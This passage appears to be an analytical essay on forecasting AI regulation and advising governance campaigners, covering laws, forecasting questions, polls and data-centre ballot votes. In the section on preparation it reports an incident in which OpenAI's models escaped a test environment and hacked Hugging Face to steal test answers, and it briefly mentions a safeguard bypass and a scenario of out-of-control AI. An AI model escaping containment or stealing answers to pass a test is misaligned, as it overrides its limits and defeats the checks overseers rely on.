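In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by purpose. It set strict rules for systems that screen job applicants and almost none for spam filters. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do both. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap obvious, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that build such models. The final text, agreed that December, has a chapter on general-purpose models.

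Specialists had noticed the problem of general-purpose AI before the public did. The EU's member governments had been discussing it since late 2021, and the version of the AI Act they adopted six days after ChatGPT's release already covered it. But France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, a few weeks before the final deal. A forecaster in 2021 could have been right that the EU would pass an AI law within a few years and still have missed those rules, which are among its most important parts.

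In late August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes about 15% of the bills that reach him, so the base rate implied an 85% chance that he would sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September, so a forecaster who relied on the base rate would have had a squared error of 0.72.

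There were good reasons to put the probability below 85%. Several large AI companies and prominent Californian Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, and on 17 September Newsom said he worried about its chilling effect. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same state senator that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Someone who predicted in 2024 that California would regulate the biggest AI models was right about the direction, but a year early and wrong about how strict the law would be.

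The third surprise went against the AI industry. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. On 29 June two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, agreed on a five-year version, and some form of the ban seemed likely to become law. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

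That margin makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Granovetter's thresholds fit this vote quite well, since few senators wanted to be on record defending an unpopular provision that was going to fail anyway. A forecaster could reasonably have given the ban an even chance on 29 June.

### Two forecasts that came true

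The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the RAND research institute, asked its members whether the federal government would "enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes regulation" of AI systems or their development before 1 January 2026. In early December 2025 the consensus was 1%. One member had forecast 5% in June. Congress passed no such law, so both forecasts scored very well, although 1% was an easy forecast to make with less than four weeks left.

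The word "substantively" mattered here, because with looser wording the answer could have been yes. Trump had signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them. A consensus of 1% makes sense only if forecasters thought this act did not count.

The same site's members did change their minds about export controls. At the end of July 2025 they gave a 56% chance that the US would introduce or expand controls on advanced AI chips, cloud computing or model weights that year. By early December they had lowered it to 10%.

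Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) concerned foreigners' access to AI models through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model. In October 2025, its 93 forecasters put the chance of a restriction by the end of that year at 1.9%. None came by then, but one came on 12 June 2026, less than six months later.

The Metaculus forecast was good, but a reader who took it as reassurance about the following year would have been badly misled. If the risk had stayed at the October level, the chance of a restriction by mid-June would have been only about 5 or 6%. But the risk rose because the models became much better at finding security flaws.

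### A restriction that did not count

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year and the risk is constant, the experts' 25% works out at about 1% a month.

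Two days after the survey closed, the US Commerce Department used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company therefore had to switch off both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards that the company considered minor. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

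The institute ruled that the directive did not meet its wording, because the models had already been released.

The next case was harder to classify. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed the next day, but called the limits temporary and warned that this much government oversight should not become permanent (Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* (2026)). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after government testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6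 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

This looks a lot like a government restricting an initial public release on safety grounds. But a White House official denied that the government had cleared anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The official pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licences. The institute had said it would monitor GPT-5.6 to see whether the government's actions met its criteria.

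A third question also depends heavily on such details. Manifold's play-money market *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, which had only a handful of traders, stood at 40% in mid-June. It resolves "yes" if, before 2027, a government legally requires either company to restrict a general-purpose model on security or safety grounds, whether or not the model is already public.

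| Question | Anthropic directive, 12 June | GPT-5.6 request, 25 June |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: US restricts foreign access before 2026 | Right kind of event, but after the deadline | After the deadline |
| Forecasting Research Institute: US, UK or EU restricts an initial public release | No, the models were already public | Unclear, because the government only asked |
| Manifold: legal requirement on OpenAI or xAI before 2027 | No, it applied to a different company | Probably not, because OpenAI agreed voluntarily |

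Within two weeks the US government had limited access to the newest models of two leading AI companies, and neither step clearly met the terms of any of the three questions. The wording also has a large effect on scores. If the GPT-5.6 limits count, an expert who gave a 25% probability by 2028 has a squared error of 0.56. If they don't count and nothing else happens by then, the error is 0.06. Forecasters would learn more from a set of related questions, for example one on any government action that delays a model, one on legally binding orders, and one on binding orders before release. The broadest question must have the highest probability, and the gaps between the answers would show whether people disagree about what governments will do or only about how they will do it.

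The reasons forecasters gave are more informative than their numbers. Those who expected a restriction soon pointed to powers the EU would gain in August 2026, but the US government acted first. Those who expected a long wait argued that companies' own restraint would take the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate a product's use and not its release. Their argument fairly described the form events took in June, and their main mistake was to conclude from it that little would happen soon.

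The government later lifted its restrictions on Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and to work with the government on future releases. None of this required a vote in Congress, so forecasters who watched only legislation would have missed it.

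### Did attitudes change, or attention?

Both changed during 2026, but attention changed more. The best evidence is from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because this progressive polling group measured both over the same ten months. I have added two Gallup series to its figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
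|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| Choose AI as one of five top priorities for the president and Congress | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, October 2026 |
| Workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 |
| Name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | Under 1%, January 2026 | Under 1%, July 2026 |

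The third row is from Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). The last row is from Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), where the figure never rose above 1% between January and July.

A six-point rise in ten months is fast for an attitude, but it is only a little more than chance could produce if Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time. The thermostat model would have predicted the direction of the change, because a Republican president was promoting light regulation of AI.

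Navigator and Gallup get different results on salience partly because they measure it differently. Navigator's respondents pick five issues from a list that includes AI, while Gallup's have to think of it themselves. Gallup's series also stops in July, before most of the rise Navigator recorded. But other autumn polls suggest that AI was still a minor issue for most voters. AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Even in Navigator's October poll, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, almost three times as many as chose AI.

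Comparing polls from different pollsters can suggest a trend where there is none. Half of the voters in the September poll said AI was moving too fast. In early October, 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll said so (Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Plotted together, these results would show a 14-point jump in three weeks, but the polls covered different groups, and an organization campaigning on AI had commissioned the first.

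Large majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. In an October survey of 2,980 Americans, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate it (Millman 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The parties differ more on how dangerous AI is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered its risks very serious.

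### The September surge

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Navigator's measure of salience rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in early October.

Navigator's figure had already risen by four points before the resignation, so the resignation can't have been the focusing event that caused all of this. Voters were also hearing about data centres and jobs in the last weeks of an election campaign, and monthly polls can't separate these influences.

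Nobody could have picked out this resignation in advance by looking at earlier ones. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and said publicly that the company was putting products before safety. His resignation made headlines for a few days, but Gallup's figure for technology was still under 1% two years later. A forecaster who treated each such departure as a sign of a coming surge would have raised several false alarms before being right.

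Whether the surge will last is also uncertain. Attention to race relations faded after the 2020 protests, as attention to abortion did after the *Dobbs* ruling. If attention to AI follows the same course, it will fall during 2027. But new models and job losses may keep renewing it, which a single court ruling could not do.

### Forty out of forty-one

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, had much clearer results at the ballot box. On 3 November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centre measures. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

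Yet Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". The two results are compatible because people who are already voting can decide a local ballot measure without caring much about it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

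The ballot results were fairly easy to forecast for anyone who knew that a vote was coming. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) reported in September that a poll by The Economist and YouGov had found about two-thirds of Americans opposed to new data centres in their own communities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited another poll that put opposition to an AI data centre at 72%. A side with the support of two-thirds of voters has far more than a two-thirds chance of winning. If opposition averaged 67% and varied between places with a standard deviation of 10 points, opponents would lose about one contest in 22, or roughly two of the 41.

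These contests took place where somebody had put the issue on the ballot, so they can't show how people would vote in towns that want the tax revenue. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, warned at a *Newsweek* event against reading the results as a mandate for a national ban. But they suggest opposition crosses party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in the places that passed restrictions.

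The speed of the backlash was harder to foresee than the votes. Chris Borick, a political scientist at Lehigh University, told NPR that the situation had changed for elected officials and "they were not ready for that to happen". There had been early signs in places with many data centres. Juli Briskman, a county supervisor in northern Virginia, says her opposition began in 2020. But a national survey question about AI would have missed the issue, because people were objecting to noise, electricity bills, water use and secret deals as well as to the technology. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups described the data centres as "soulless".

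### The protest in the scenario

One well-known forecast did include a public backlash. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the story, people fear for their jobs in late 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In October 2027, after a newspaper reveals that a company's most advanced AI is out of control, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

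The scenario has no probabilities, so it can't have a Brier score, but parts of it are specific enough to check. It was right about the direction of opinion and about the fear of losing jobs, which rose seven points in a year in Gallup's polls. It was less useful about where opposition would appear. Its protesters gather in the capital, while the people NPR interviewed were confronting their representatives in city halls and county commission chambers.

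The 20% figure can be tested directly against Gallup's monthly question. AI would have to rise from under 1% to 20% in the fifteen months from July 2026 to October 2027. The nearest precedent is the rise of pollution around 1970, which produced the Clean Air Act. That rise was similar in size but took two years, and it was measured with a slightly different question. A rise that large is therefore possible, but AI's would have to be faster. Attention to AI would also have to be much higher than it was after Coxon's resignation, when AI was still last on a list of 13 issues.

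## How should AI governance advocates plan if dates cannot be forecast?

Campaigners for AI regulation have to decide how much to spend on preparation without knowing when, or whether, they will get a chance to pass a law. They can keep a bill, its supporters and its technical details ready all the time, which costs money every year. Or they can wait for a sign that a chance is near before preparing, which is cheaper but may leave them too little time. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

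### Standing ready or waiting for a signal

Suppose a policy window opens in 15% of years. When one opens, a campaign with nothing prepared has a 10% chance of getting a good law, and a campaign that has prepared has a 40% chance. If V is what the law would be worth to the campaign, being ready is worth

0.15 × (0.40 − 0.10) × V = 0.045V a year

or 4.5% of the law's value.

Suppose a warning sign comes before half of all windows but also appears in 5% of the years without one. A campaign that prepares only when it sees the sign will prepare in 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 11.75% of years. It gets half the benefit of preparing every year for about an eighth of the cost.

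As a middle course, the campaign could keep a small core ready at a fifth of the full cost and pay for the rest when the sign appears. We assume that keeping this core ready raises the chance of a good law to 25%.

| Plan | Yearly gain, as a share of V | Cost, as a share of full readiness | Best plan if full readiness costs, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fully ready | 4.5% | 100% | Under 1.6% of V |
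| Small core, expanded on the signal | 3.4% | 29% | 1.6% to 6.4% of V |
| Prepare only on the signal | 2.25% | 12% | 6.4% to 19% of V |
| Never prepare | 0 | 0 | Over 19% of V |

The two plans that use the signal work only if preparation takes less time than the warning gives. Past warnings were often short. The Senate passed its version of Sarbanes-Oxley 20 days after WorldCom disclosed its false accounts, and the 2022 climate bill was revived within two weeks of its apparent failure. If a campaign needs six months to draft a bill and find sponsors, and the signal comes three weeks ahead, waiting for the signal to prepare gains nothing, though the small core would still gain 2.25% of V.

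The signal in the example is also about as good as any researchers have found. A window follows 64% of its alarms, compared with 58% for the administration's support in the lobbying study.

Nobody has measured how much preparation helps. If preparation raises the chance of a good law from 10% to only 20%, standing readiness is worth 1.5% of V a year instead of 4.5%. Most of this year's draft will still be usable next year, so a campaign does not have to start over. But drafts on AI go out of date faster than most, as the European Commission found when ChatGPT appeared 19 months after it proposed the AI Act in 2021.

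### What there is to prepare

A ready campaign has a draft text, sponsors who will introduce it, technical standards for which AI systems the law covers and how to test them, and a coalition that will defend it under pressure. Events in the summer of 2026 showed how quickly the text and the sponsors can matter. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

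Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. According to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*, the bill would require the largest developers to build controls that can shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use those controls. A bill like that takes more than two days to draft, so most of the work probably came earlier. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had also started early. They released a draft of what became the FRONTIER Act by 4 June (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)) and introduced it in July.

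Four other proposals in circulation have different parts ready.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both from the left of American politics, announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which already has a text. They summarize it as a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules, and prison terms of up to 20 years. Staff at several leading AI companies support it. Its weak point is the technical standard, which bans any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. People already disagree about which systems meet that standard.

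Anthropic's draft bill, published by Politico on 16 October, has the most detailed test for when the government may block a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve either more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. But the draft lacked a coalition. Safety campaigners attacked it within days, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

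AI companies have themselves proposed agreed limits on how capable AI may become. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They proposed measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The most important companies are therefore discussing limits, but governments cannot write them into law without an agreed measure of capability.

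Britain plans to seek agreement on its Manchester Compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies. Andy Burnham wants G20 members to agree on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain has put the compact ahead of its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so if the talks fail, British campaigners will have lost a year or more.

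Nearly all these texts include testing by someone outside the company. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft both require outside evaluators, the compact has independent checks, and the Sanders–Casar bill has federal reviews. A campaign that works out in detail who may test a model, and how, could therefore use that work in almost any policy window. Outside testing is also the least developed part of existing drafts. Anthropic's version lets evaluators certify themselves, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes a lawyer who expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

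Some preparation has a known deadline. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a serious incident, which they call a warning shot, but the term is loose. In one definition that AI Impacts records, a warning shot must be a global catastrophe. The same page defines a "fire alarm" as something that makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable, whether or not it causes harm. This is close to what starts a cascade in Kuran's theory, where people wait until they expect others to speak. Campaigners who say they are waiting for a warning shot should say whether they mean a catastrophe or a fire alarm, because a fire alarm could come from a resignation or a leaked document.

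There are good precedents for expecting an incident to produce regulation. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 led to two international conventions by that September, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Some security experts told Kahn and Forlini that politicians would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American reactor accident of 1979. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University thought that the Hugging Face attack might not bring regulation by itself, but that several alarming events close together could.

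People remember these precedents because something followed. Three Mile Island changed American nuclear rules but produced no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011, rated as severe as Chernobyl on the official scale, led only to a non-binding international plan. International bodies were also ready before both Chernobyl and the ozone hole, but AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which organized the Chernobyl conventions.

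*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports an immediate halt to building more general AI. It argues that an event can bring an adequate response only if it happens early enough, is sudden, shocking and unexpected, clearly involves AI, and turns people against further AI development. A suitable policy must also be available. An AI-assisted pandemic might fail to bring that response because nobody could prove that AI was involved, just as the origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute. A cyberattack might fail to do so because governments would respond by buying AI for defence.

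Recent events partly support that last prediction. Burnham ordered reviews of the British government's cyber defences after an attack on its benefits and pensions department that he thought AI tools had enabled. But he called for international limits on AI in the same speech, so a government can do both. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a worse precedent, the American response to Sputnik. The Soviet satellite shocked Americans in 1957, and their government sped up the space race.

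The Hugging Face attack is the best test so far. It was sudden, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and bills already existed. The attack prompted several more, including one on identifying AI agents (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)). *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the attack a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation and binding rules. Yet eight weeks after the disclosure, no bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump was calling the alarm over AI a "hoax". In late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us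 all’* (2026)).

People who believe in warning shots can reasonably answer that the attack was too mild to count because nobody died, but then they are waiting for something much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. If it happens, experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four, and by 2035 at one in two. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Superforecasters' answers imply 18% and 35%. So even if every such event led to a good law, advocates who relied on one would probably still be waiting in 2035.

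Others think no disaster is necessary. *Warning shots: a theory*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake. Out-of-control AI would threaten them too, so they should react as they would to a possible war. The post compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But governments responded by building the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to disarm. One reader replied that most people form beliefs about danger emotionally, and suggested vivid fictional scenarios as a substitute for a real disaster.

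Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, refuses to hope for a disaster. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already understand what it means. On this view, campaigners should do much the same work beforehand whether or not they expect a warning shot.

### What each strategy assumes about time

Supporters of a pause or ban have to assume that dangerous systems may arrive before the next good window, or before any warning. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. If so, a law that needs ten years of coalition-building would come too late. But pushing for a pause or ban now has a low chance of success. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the Sanders–Casar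 bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Its supporters can still argue that a strong bill that fails makes a lighter one easier to pass, as in California, where SB 53 followed a year after the veto of SB 1047, though one case in one state is weak evidence for that.

Supporters of incremental rules assume there is time for more than one law, and that the first will help the next. Trahan says her bill should "just be the start". If a small law creates an agency with staff who can test models, the government will be better prepared for the next policy window. But under the thermostat model, support for "more" regulation should fall once a law passes, and attention may move on as well. At the post-election event Mills reported on, Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, argued that an issue-by-issue approach would be too slow and that "we need to go big".

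Opponents of early regulation have different aims. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, thinks that leading companies want complicated rules that smaller rivals can't meet. House Speaker Mike Johnson fears that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, complained that American models with safeguards refused to help his company analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese one. All of them have to assume that waiting will do little harm, either because the danger is distant or because companies will restrain themselves in the meantime.

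Some safety campaigners also fear that a weak law might prevent a stronger one. Hashim makes this argument about Anthropic's draft, which would override state laws on advanced AI and give the Commerce Department no power to tighten standards later. Extending the earlier example shows that whether to accept a weak law depends on how much time is left. A campaign that is always ready has a 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% chance of a good law each year. Suppose Congress offers a weak law worth 30% as much, and passing it would rule out the good one.

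| Years before the law is needed | Chance of a good law by then, always ready | Chance of a good law by then, never prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 46% | 14% |

A campaigner who thinks the law is needed within five years should accept the weak law, though it is only slightly better than holding out. One who thinks there are ten years should hold out, unless the weak law's protection in the meantime is very valuable. A campaign with nothing prepared should accept the weak law in either case. So two people who want the same law can disagree about a compromise solely because they disagree about how soon AI will make that law necessary.

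The choice is less stark if the weak law has an end date. FRONTIER would override state laws on AI development for only three years, so everyone would know years ahead when Congress had to revisit the subject. Romano proposes sunset clauses for financial laws for similar reasons.

### Using forecasts

Conditional forecasts are more useful to a campaign than a single probability that a law will pass. The campaign could ask forecasters for the chance of a federal testing law within a year if the president endorses one, if he doesn't, if an AI incident kills 50 people, and if control of the Senate changes. The answers show which event matters most and therefore where to spend money. If the chance is 40% with the president's support and 3% without it, spending another million dollars to persuade the public will achieve little unless it also persuades the president.

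History suggests that the positions of the administration and the industry are the early indicators to watch. The administration's position was the best predictor in the lobbying study, and the American chemical industry accepted international limits on CFCs a year before the Montreal Protocol. The AI industry's position has begun to move. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to Cappelletti, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for more government oversight by September, but Trump resisted. Going by their record, Trump's position deserves more weight than the industry's. Polls deserve less weight than either, because majorities already want regulation and few people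 vote on it.

A campaign can also decide in advance what it will do when a particular event happens. Without a written rule, every resignation or leak looks like the moment to act, and staff argue about it while the window closes. The rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A congressional committee schedules a vote on a bill covering advanced AI | Move staff to that committee's members and send them prepared amendments |
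| The president endorses mandatory testing | Ask sponsors to introduce the full text within a week |
| An AI incident kills 50 people or does $1 billion of damage | Publish a prepared explanation and bill within two days |
| No committee vote by the end of 2027 | Move half of the federal budget to the states |

The last rule matters because campaigners find it hard to give up. Governments can also use triggers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have an agency coordinate the emergency response to a serious AI incident. The agency could then investigate and order AI companies to improve their security. If legislators grant those powers beforehand, officials won't have to ask for them during a crisis.

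Finally, a campaign can work on Congress, state legislatures, federal agencies and international talks at the same time. If each had an independent 15% chance of a window for policy change in a given year, there would be a 48% chance that at least one opened. The true figure is lower because one election or incident can affect all of them. The 2005 marriage plan took a similar approach, with targets in many states before a national ruling. The drawback is that four weak efforts may all fail where one strong effort would have succeeded. Work that is useful to all four efforts, such as standards for evaluators, reduces that risk.

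### How campaigners' forecasts go wrong

Campaigners tend to overrate their chances, partly because they spend their days with people who agree with them. In September 2026, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, who had his own AI bill, told them that passing one would probably be impossible even in the session after the elections. In October, Hashim, who wants a stronger law than Anthropic proposed, wrote that the window felt "wide open". Both accounts may be accurate, since Hashim was describing attention and Kennedy was judging whether a bill could pass. A campaign that confused the two would hire staff for a vote before one was scheduled.

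A campaign can check whether it is too optimistic by comparing its forecasts with those of people who have no stake in the result. AI systems have made these outside forecasts less expensive to get. The campaign should also run the readiness calculation with the outsiders' numbers. If staff think preparation raises the chance of a law by 30 percentage points and outsiders say 10, the outsiders' figure is safer to budget with.

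Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. A legislator who reads that a bill has a 5% chance of passing has less reason to sponsor it, which makes it even less likely to pass. A high number may attract sponsors who want to be on the winning side, but it also alerts opponents. When tobacco companies saw local smoking bans spreading, they lobbied for state laws to block them. Campaigners are therefore tempted to publish whatever number helps most. Once journalists and legislators notice, they will ignore the campaign's later numbers, including the honest ones.

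Prediction markets don't remove this problem, because someone with money and a motive may be able to move a market as thin as the one on Waxman–Markey. A campaign that uses a market price to decide when to spend its budget should first check who is trading.
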